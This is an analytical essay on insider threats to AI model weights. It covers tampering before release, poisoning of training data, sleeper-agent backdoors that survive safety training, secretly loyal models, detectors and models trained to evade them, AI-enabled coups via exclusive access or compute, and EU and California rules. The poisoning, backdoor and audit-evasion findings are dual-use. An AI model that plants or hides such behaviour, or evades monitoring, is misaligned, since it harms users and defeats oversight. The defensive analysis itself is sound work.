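This objection is correct for published weights. A developer that wants to protect its know-how should restrict access to its code, data and documents, but it can let every employee read the published weights.

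The objection is weaker for unpublished weights, because an employee who takes them can learn the architecture and distil the model before competitors have access to it. If the developer publishes the weights a few weeks later, though, it loses only a few weeks' head start.

A training run reads the data and code and writes the checkpoints, so the account that runs it needs access to all three. A company may well keep them on the same system under the same permissions. If it opened that system to all staff because the weights were about to become public, it would expose the data and code too. It can easily avoid this by copying the released file elsewhere and leaving the original permissions alone, so the shared system is no reason to keep restricting staff access to the published file.

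Shared systems have a larger effect on the cost of the controls. For a small model in the earlier invented example, two-person approval and logs cost $1 million a year but prevented only $300,000 of harm. If the developer already spends $800,000 of that million to protect its code and data with the same system, extending the controls to the weights costs another $200,000, which is less than the harm prevented. A fully open project cannot share the cost this way because it has little know-how to protect.

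## Tampering with weights before they are published

An insider could alter a model before its release, so Premise 1 of the argument, that controls exist to stop weights from reaching outsiders, is incomplete. The insider would not need to take anything out of the company, because the company itself would distribute the altered weights to everyone who downloads the model.

### What an insider could plant

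The change might be a backdoor, which needs a trigger, or a bias that needs none, such as a tendency to recommend one supplier's products. It might also be a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines this as a case where somebody has deliberately caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Some secret loyalties are close to ordinary backdoors, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action. In others, the model would judge for itself when and how to help that actor.

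Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists company employees, foreign powers and misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that company leaders are unusually well placed to carry out such an attack, since they have access, cover for what they do and a lasting hold on power. It also predicts that several states will have covert insider access to the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. Banerjee counts secret changes as well as unauthorised ones as failures of integrity, which would include a change that an executive has authorised but hardly anyone else knows about.

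Tampering does more harm when a model is widely used. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people share and reuse models because training is expensive, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can affect many users. Once someone discovers the change, the publisher can only warn people and upload a clean version, because it cannot recall the copies. By then, some users will have built their own models on the altered one. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm.

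### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few insiders could add unnoticed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although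 the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens.

The researchers also poisoned a later stage of training, in which an existing model learned to refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with these requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

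An outsider who wants to poison a model has to put documents on the web and hope that the developer collects them and doesn't filter them out. An employee who prepares training data can add poisoned documents after filtering. However, producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small by the standards of 2026. More complicated behaviour takes more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a model learned a fixed-trigger backdoor from fewer than 1,000 examples but learned a secret loyalty much more slowly.

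### Whether later training removes it

Post-training may not undo tampering with a base model. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others, mostly at Anthropic, tested this on models in which they had planted backdoors. One model usually wrote secure code but wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, whether it used supervised examples, reinforcement learning or adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour). Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

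This shows only that safety training can fail. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

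Defenders can also try to detect when a backdoor activates. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes simple detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They scored above 99 percent on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random triggering prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one. But these detectors reveal a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. A company can run one on its own service, but people who download the weights may not.

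### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical test can find a well-made backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor so that changing a few insignificant digits in any application would get it approved, and the bank could not detect the backdoor.

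The theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, here labelled +1 and −1. An honest training procedure returns a classifier h. A dishonest one returns a classifier g together with a secret key. Whoever has the key can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(g) = 1]|

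is negligible. D = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor, and "efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power as the key gets longer. So a test would accuse the honest classifier almost exactly as often as the dishonest one.

The dishonest trainer's power depends on what the tester sees. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later proved a related result for some deep networks.

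| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Digital signatures are secure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Classifiers trained with a method called Random Fourier Features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | The Sparse PCA problem is hard |
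| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | None |

The first row matters little for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the model has the weights. The second and third are more relevant because they hold even for a tester who can inspect everything. In both cases, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm needs. But the networks are very simple compared with a large language model, which has dozens of hidden layers (stages of calculation between input and output).

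In the work by Bogdanov and colleagues, even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the backdoored model from the clean one. However, the backdoor relies on a first layer of fixed random numbers, which large language models don't normally have. It lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, but it does not make the model obey a command or write insecure code.

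*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one earlier method for building undetectable backdoors works on language models but relies on a form of encryption that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers a practical method for modern networks but only conjectures that the backdoor is undetectable. It therefore remains unproven whether someone could practically hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary large language model.

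Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit in the other direction. The proof covers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which teach it to recognise triggers. If the training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the rule for recognising the triggers. An attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

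Kaneko's result suggests which kinds of access are most dangerous, though it doesn't help a defender who has never seen a trigger. The known cryptographic backdoors require control over the weights or over the randomness used in training, which an insider may have but an outsider who plants documents on the web does not.

### How well current tests work

Tests work best on simple backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that makes a model repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for likely triggers. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and five of six that made models write insecure code. It did not flag any of the 13 clean models. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and most of the triggers were fixed phrases. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026),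 in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead trained a public model to imitate the suspect one on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed internally. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for each of eight models with backdoors. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. An attacker who trained against the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, the researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, and an auditor with a less suitable collection might find less.

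*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of a trusted earlier version and a few clean models made from that version. In 14 of 14 small models, it picked out part of the trigger from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The method failed on all eight further models that Khilar trained to evade it, and their backdoors still worked perfectly. Insiders are more likely than outsiders to know which tests the company runs, and they may also have altered the earlier version, leaving no trusted version for the comparison.

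Hidden behaviour without a fixed trigger is harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of the audits. The best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of December 2026, so an auditor using one of those might do better.

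Lamerton and Roger had less success detecting a narrower loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already leaned that way. The models did so in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and behaved normally in nearly all others. Auditors with prepared questions detected nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. All of these tests used only the models' answers, so they do not show what an auditor with the weights could have found.

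### What outsiders have found in published models

A defender of the argument can say that publication itself protects against tampering. Anyone can inspect, test and retrain open weights, so a publisher has far more people checking its work than a closed developer does. Some of the best tests require the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the company's scanner cannot check models available only through an API. An insider might also hesitate to plant something that thousands of strangers could examine for years.

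Researchers have already found political leanings in popular open models by inspecting them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal workings of pairs of models without specifying what to look for. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model based on it that aligned answers with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up or down changed how much the model censored itself. They found a similar feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. In a version of gpt-oss, they found a feature that made the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

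Company policy, government rules or the training data could explain all of these, so they are not evidence of tampering by an insider. But a bias an insider planted might look much the same from outside, and a researcher who found it could not tell who had put it there. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and others, reports a case with a similar difficulty, in which a deployed frontier model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

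None of these studies reports a backdoor that an insider had secretly planted in a widely used open model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the tests were to find one. Suppose that a share p of published models have a backdoor, and that a test detects a share d of those and never accuses a clean model. For a model that passes the test, the chance of a backdoor is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

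If p is 1 percent (an invented figure) and d is 36 in 41, the chance falls to about 0.12 percent. If the test catches only a tenth of the backdoors a well-informed insider would plant, the chance falls to about 0.9 percent.

The developers of Gaperon, a family of open models, included harmless triggers for research. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studies these models, suggests that backdoors introduced in the first stage of training may work through the components a model normally uses. Tests that look for unusual internal activity could then miss them.

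Having the weights has also helped auditors less than one might expect. In AuditBench, the tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent it prompts. Outside inspection usually begins after release, when people are already using the model. Inspection makes tampering riskier for the insider and easier to discover, but the developer still has to try to prevent it.

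### Approving changes and keeping records

Two-person approval addresses the risk most directly. It should cover changes to the training data and code, the source of the random numbers, and the choice of checkpoint for release. The second person has to be able to examine the change, because approving a million documents after reading only the file name provides little protection.

Software can help read the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate training conversations for how worrying they were, and it identified poisoned examples that no audit of the finished models had revealed. It became less precise as the share of poisoned examples fell, and the lowest share they tested was about 3 percent. The developer would have to screen everything to catch an attack like the one Souly and colleagues studied, because a random sample of 100 documents would include a poisoned one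 only about once in 6,000 tries, assuming all documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, so only they can run this check. They should not leave it to the people whose work it examines. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training system could compromise the monitor too, and cites a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter.

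The company should record the data, code, settings and random numbers used in each training run, along with the checkpoint it produced. If someone later discovers poisoned documents, the company can identify every model trained on them. A reviewer can also repeat part of the run and compare the results. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter possibility, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm. The random numbers would have to come from the verifier or from several parties together, since a dishonest trainer could otherwise choose them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the proof cannot show that the agreed data were harmless.

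### What a signature proves

A developer can protect the finished file with a signed hash. A hash of this sort is a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. The developer signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

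A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If someone replaces the file on the download page, or uploads an altered copy elsewhere under the developer's name, the signature check fails. An unsigned checksum offers less protection, because whoever replaces the file may be able to replace the checksum too.

A signature does not prove that the file is sound. Suppose a contractor adds 250 poisoned documents to the training data. The company trains the model, tests it without finding the trigger, and signs the result. Every downloader who checks the signature will correctly learn that the file came from the company, but the file will still contain the backdoor. Like a plain checksum, the signature would also match a checkpoint that an insider had swapped in before signing.

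The developer can extend the protection to earlier stages by having staff sign each one, from the approved data to the final checkpoint. This would expose a swapped checkpoint, which would not match the signed record of the training run, but not the contractor's documents if a colleague had approved them. People who retrain the model produce a different file that the original signature doesn't cover, so they need to sign their own version and state which one they started from.

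The signing key also needs protection, preferably in a device that works only when two people approve. This may not stop an executive who can order both to approve. Someone outside the executive's control would have to be one of the two approvers, or at least hold a copy of the records.

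## Whether publication removes an insider's advantage in power

An executive who can order two colleagues to approve a release might also arrange for only himself and a few others to use a very capable model, which might help them seize political power or keep power they already had. This risk, like tampering, is a reason to control insiders. Publishing the weights seems to be a direct remedy, since no small group can have sole use of a model that anyone can download.

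### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. It starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, someone seizing power would need far fewer people to cooperate.

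Besides AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a leader, the report is concerned with exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI that would be very helpful in a coup, for example because it can design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers. According to the report, only a few organisations can afford to develop the best models, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number further. Once AI does AI research better than people, the leading organisation may pull far ahead of the rest. Its chief executive, or an official in charge of it, could then restrict the newest models to a small circle, citing security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of highly capable AI workers.

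An insider might have AI systems develop autonomous weapons, with no human engineers who could alert the public, or hack into weapons that the armed forces already use. He would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. A slower route would be to use AI for propaganda, political strategy and finding loopholes in the constitution.

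This is a forecast that depends on AI being able to replace most of the people a coup now needs. Davidson and his co-authors recommend several precautions, including strong security against insiders and sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties. Publishing the weights would be the most thorough way to share them.

### The argument from balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg argues for wide access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on August 10, 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He reasons similarly that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. Zuckerberg concludes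 that safety comes from a balance of power. He thinks the most dangerous course for human control over AI would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Meta could spread access by publishing weights or by offering a free service, and Zuckerberg wants to do both. Publishing weights gives better protection against a company's own leaders. An executive planning a coup could cut off the service's users, or change the model so that it refused to help his opponents, but he could not do either to copies that people had already downloaded.

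Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24, argues that open weights strengthen competition among companies, which keeps the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that people can misuse closed models in ways outsiders cannot detect. An executive's secret use of a closed model would be misuse of this kind, though the letter does not discuss coups. More than 200 organisations eventually signed. Google joined over the first weekend, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

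Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and he agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argued that it was irrelevant whether that government also published weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security service. He thought keeping advanced chips from such governments would do more good.

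Amodei also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Both men have a commercial interest in their positions. Meta wants as many people as possible to use its models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei was writing about states and did not discuss executives of AI companies, including his own. But his point about secret models applies to them too, because publishing one model does not remove the advantage of a few people who keep another secret. His virus example also shows a limit of the comparison with lawyers. Opposing lawyers do the same kind of work under the same rules, but attacking may be much easier or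 harder than defending.

### An insider with a newer model

The balance of power Zuckerberg describes requires everyone to have roughly the same model. But the best open models are about four months behind the best closed models on sale, and further behind the models some companies use internally.

How much power four months would give an insider depends on how fast AI is improving. If better methods double what a developer can get from the same chips every d months, a lead of g months multiplies it by

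2^(g ÷ d)

At the doubling time of eight months that RAND cited for 2012 to 2023, a four-month lead gives a factor of 2^(4 ÷ 8), or about 1.4. If AI takes over most AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead gives a factor of 2^4, or 16. Open models would still be four months behind, but an insider's advantage would be much larger. According to the report by Davidson and his co-authors, this is also when a coup becomes most feasible.

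Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic about the gap between closed and open models. If the closed models are safe and an open one is dangerous, people have about six months to use the closed models to warn others and prepare a defence. This works only if the people in charge of the newest models use them to protect everyone else. In a coup by those people, the public would have to defend itself with older models.

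Publishing older models can reduce what an insider could do with a newer, unpublished one. If people have already used the older models to repair most of the flaws in military and government software, the newer model will find fewer to exploit. However, a hacker may need only one flaw that the older models missed.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg also proposes that companies give the government checkpoints of new models during training. Company leaders would then not have sole access, and a second institution might notice what the models could do. However, officials would have models that the public lacked, and Davidson and his co-authors fear coups by heads of government as well as by executives. Sharing the checkpoints with several independent bodies, such as a legislature's experts and outside auditors, would reduce this danger, but each additional recipient could leak them.

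Security measures can concentrate access to an unpublished model. RAND's caps on the number of people who may work with the weights make theft harder, but they would also suit a chief executive who wanted a model for himself and a few allies. A company can avoid this by letting only a handful of people copy the weights while many more use the model through a monitored interface and know what it can do.

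### The same model with more computing power

If both sides in a lawsuit have the same superintelligent lawyer, but one side can run a million copies of it, the two sides are not equal. An insider at an AI company could have this kind of advantage over people who have downloaded the same weights.

Muse Spark Open, Meta's large open model, shows how large the difference is. Even at 4 bits per weight, it needs 493 gigabytes of memory (Voorhees, 2026, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*). That takes two of Apple's 512-gigabyte Mac Studio desktops. When Meta released the model, Apple had not yet put these desktops on sale or announced a price, but a version with half the memory cost over $11,000, so two 512-gigabyte machines would probably cost well over $22,000.

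The speed of such a setup depends mainly on how fast the machines can read the weights. The 42 billion weights that the model uses for each token take up about 21 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Meta gives the machine's reading speed as 1.2 terabytes per second, so the limit for one machine is

1,200 ÷ 21 ≈ 57 tokens per second

Two machines that split the work perfectly could be faster, but real systems lose time in other ways. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* gives about 21 tokens per second for two older Mac Studios running a different open model, so 40 tokens per second is a reasonable figure for the new pair.

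A company's data centre can serve many conversations at once because its chips can read a set of weights once and use them for many users. NVIDIA reported that 288 of its chips ran DeepSeek-R1, an open model of broadly similar size, at 2,705,130 tokens per second in total, or about 9,400 per chip. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) reported 13,000 tokens per second per chip when the same model was writing answers.

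Suppose an insider controls 16,000 such chips and runs one copy of the model on every eight. The comparison below uses the lower figure of 9,400 tokens per second per chip.

| | Two desktop machines | 16,000 data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 1 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per second | 40 | 150 million |
| Conversations at 40 tokens per second | 1 | 3.76 million |
| Tasks of a million tokens each, per day | 3.5 | 13 million |

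These figures are rough. Benchmarks show chips at their best, and long tasks, in which the model keeps track of a lot of text, run more slowly. The desktops could also handle a few conversations at once. But even at a tenth of the figure in the table, the data centre would let the insider run 376,000 conversations at the same time.

An insider's advantage from running many copies of a model is greatest for work that splits into independent parts, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws or writing a different message to every voter. It is much smaller for a plan in which each step depends on the one before, because a thousand copies cannot start the tenth step until one of them has finished the ninth.

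Zuckerberg accepts the general point in Meta's essay, where he argues that police and armed forces will be able to keep criminals in check partly because their greater computing power will let them get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, having more chips gives an AI company's leaders an advantage over the public, even when both have the same model. In the open letter, Microsoft and the other signatories implicitly recognise the problem too, since they ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers.

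Outsiders who need more computing power than desktops provide can turn to several cloud companies that rent out chips or run Muse Spark Open for customers. At an invented price of $5 per chip per hour, 16,000 chips would cost $1.92 million a day. A government or a large company could pay this, if a supplier had that many chips free. Publication therefore helps considerably to balance power among large institutions. If one company's leaders attempted a coup, the state and the company's rivals could run the same model on a similar scale.

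Publication helps individuals much less, especially with the largest models. A copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which AMD fitted onto eight of its data-centre chips. MindStudio describes a cluster of four Mac Studios, at about $16,000 each, that ran the model at 14.7 tokens per second. According to DigitalOcean, which rents out chips, a model of this size needs at least eight, and a single user would pay about 40 times less by using an API. However, the company that runs the API can cut the user off.

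Chips are also necessary for making a model better. Astral Codex Ten points out that people who download open weights can use the model but cannot improve on it as a leading laboratory can. Zuckerberg considers an extreme case, in which an AI system that improves itself gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. If a laboratory with 1 percent of the world's computing power achieved this and nobody else did, its effective share would be

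0.01 × 100 = 1

compared with 0.99 for everyone else combined. Having the weights from before the improvement would not help the others much. His answer is that Meta and other companies should build enough computing capacity to keep up, while devoting a large majority of it to the goals of ordinary people. This depends on the companies' leaders keeping their word about how they use the chips, and those leaders are among the insiders whom Davidson and his co-authors worry about.

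### Use that nobody records

Staff who use an internal model through a monitored interface leave a record, but some insiders can avoid leaving one. An administrator might start a job directly on the company's chips under a misleading name, or a chief executive might exempt a confidential project from monitoring. These records matter more when AI does most of the work, because there may be no colleagues who know what is happening.

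Publication makes part of this monitoring ineffective. Someone planning a coup could ask a downloaded model for advice at home without the company knowing. Amodei's objection that nobody can easily monitor the use of open weights applies equally to insiders. Some use of Meta's own services may also go unrecorded, because Meta promises in its essay a fully private mode in which the company cannot see what people ask.

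Running a published model at home gives an insider no advantage over other people who can afford the same machines. To get one, he needs the company's unpublished models or its chips, and he normally has to use the company's systems to reach either. The company can therefore still use logs on those systems to detect the kinds of use that would make him unusually powerful.

A company can log who started a job, which model it used, how many chips it ran on, for how long, and who approved it, without recording what people write. An employee who took 1 percent of the chips in the example, or 160, for one day could complete about 130,000 tasks of a million tokens each. The same work would take the two desktop machines about 100 years. On a busy cluster, colleagues might mistake the job for a failed experiment unless someone had to explain it.

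To detect jobs missing from the log, the company can measure its total chip use and compare it with the recorded jobs. If the chips were busy for 384,000 chip-hours in a day but the log accounts for only 380,000, someone should investigate the other 4,000. The 160-chip job would have used 3,840 chip-hours in a day.

### Guarding chips instead of files

If the public has the model, limits on reading and copying the weights no longer reduce an insider's power, but limits on large computing jobs still do. A company could let staff use up to eight chips freely and require a second person's approval for anything larger. The limit would have to apply to the total across each person's or project's jobs, since otherwise an employee could avoid approval by starting 20 small jobs instead of one large one.

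Executives could override such rules, as they could the approval of releases, unless someone outside their control, such as an auditor, received the records. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share information about how they use their computing power. Zuckerberg writes that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. As he describes it, the directors' role covers releases and would not require them to examine a large internal computing job or a model the company never intended to release.

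Whether these measures count as weight-access controls depends on what they restrict. A log of who uses an unpublished model clearly counts, because it records access to weights that only the company has. A limit on the size of computing jobs restricts the use of chips, whichever model is run. A Meta engineer who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and ran hundreds of copies on Meta's chips would have much the same advantage over the public as one who did this with Muse Spark Open. No rule about access to Meta's own weights would stop him, but a limit on job size would. A cloud company that has never trained a model would need the same limit for its own staff.

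## How laws and company safety frameworks draw the line

A limit on large computing jobs makes sense whether or not a model is public, but whoever writes rules about securing weights has to decide whether the duty ends when the developer publishes them. The European Union's code of practice ends the duty at publication. California's law applies to unreleased weights, and Meta's framework sets no end date. The rules also differ in what developers have to prevent, and some cover copying at length but tampering only briefly.

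### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Under Commitment 6 of that chapter, the security commitment, signatories promise to protect their models well enough to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They must protect a model until its weights, which the text calls "parameters", "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that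 anyone can download.

This resembles the argument from openness but avoids its main mistake, because the duty applies to each model and not to the company. A signatory that publishes one model must still guard the next, so OpenAI could not use the release of gpt-oss as a reason to relax security for GPT-5.

The wording is less clear about variants. Suppose a signatory publishes a model but keeps a version that it retrained to be as dangerous as possible. If the two count as one model, the duty to protect them ends at publication. If each set of weights counts separately, the company must protect the dangerous version until it deletes it. The second reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, since publishing the ordinary version does not give outsiders the dangerous one.

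An appendix to the chapter lists measures against insiders, including background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out. Signatories should also check training data for signs of tampering. Other parts of the appendix call for limits on who has direct access to the weights.

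Commitment 6 does not name tampering among its risks, but a company that followed the appendix would make tampering harder. The contractor who slips poisoned documents into the training data might fail a background check, or a colleague might find the documents. But these measures serve a commitment about release, access and theft, and they end when that commitment lapses. That is about late enough to cover most tampering, but not an insider who replaces the file on the official download page after release.

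Other parts of the Code might require a signatory to deal with tampering. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute also commits signatories to identify a model's systemic risks and reduce them throughout the model's life, with no exemption for published weights. A backdoor in a very popular model could count as a systemic risk, but only if the company identified it as one.

### An exemption that depends on competitors

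Under the exemption for weaker models, one company's release can end another company's security commitment. For example, Meta's Muse Wonder fell slightly behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index when Moonshot published that model's weights. If Meta had signed the Code and used that index to compare models, its security commitment for Muse Wonder would have ended that day.

Commitment 6 does not specify whether an "inferior" model is one that is worse than another on average or worse at everything that matters. Muse Wonder Full still had the best score of any model on one knowledge-work test, so it would be exempt on the first reading but probably not on the second. The choice of reading could have serious consequences for a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking. Since the chapter is about systemic risk, a careful signatory would compare dangerous skills and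 ignore the average.

On either reading, the exemption makes sense for theft but much less for tampering, because the harm from a backdoor depends on how many people use the model and for what, not on whether a better model exists. Meta plans to put Muse Wonder into its Muse assistant, starting with subscribers, and to use it to develop specialised models for all Muse users. A secret loyalty in Muse Wonder could therefore spread to those models too, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher.

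In the earlier example with invented figures, a better public model removes only the benefit of preventing copying. Under the Code, however, a company could also drop its controls against tampering and misuse by staff.

Relying on the Code's exemption might not be wise. According to the Code's statement of objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act. The Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk, and a regulator could decide that an exempt model in wide use still needs some protection.

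### Which companies the EU rules reach

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral, several of which publish some of their weights. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Apart from Mistral, most of the companies best known for open weights did not sign. Meta had announced in July that it would not, and the list contained no Chinese developer.

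The AI Act still binds companies that do not sign if they offer their models in the EU, but they must find another way to show that they comply. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, pointed out that the decision would affect how Meta files in Europe.

Publishing the weights might not relieve Meta of many obligations, however. The Act spares developers of free and open-source models some of the documentation that others must provide, unless the model has systemic risk. Constantin had observed a month earlier, about Muse Spark 1.3, that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Meta's licence might not qualify as free and open-source anyway, since large companies need separate permission to use Muse Spark Open.

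The EU has two rules that favour openness. One exempts small open models from documentation requirements. The other, in the Code, ends the security duty for large models once their weights are published. It concerns only large models because the Code's security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

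This wording directly covers tampering by insiders. An engineer who swaps the checkpoint her company is about to release has modified unreleased weights, and she is an internal party. The contractor with the poisoned documents is less clearly covered, because he changes only the data, and the company's own training run then changes the weights. A developer that takes the law seriously would guard against both.

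SB 53 has no exemption for a closed model that is weaker than an open one. It also covers weights that a developer has promised to publish soon, because they are still unreleased. After publication, the clause no longer applies to those weights, and it would not cover an insider who replaced the file on the download page. The EU's Code would not cover this either.

The word "unauthorised" also arguably excludes changes to the weights ordered by someone with the authority to approve them, such as a chief executive who has the model altered to secretly favour him. This matters because Forethought's researchers consider company leaders among the most dangerous potential attackers.

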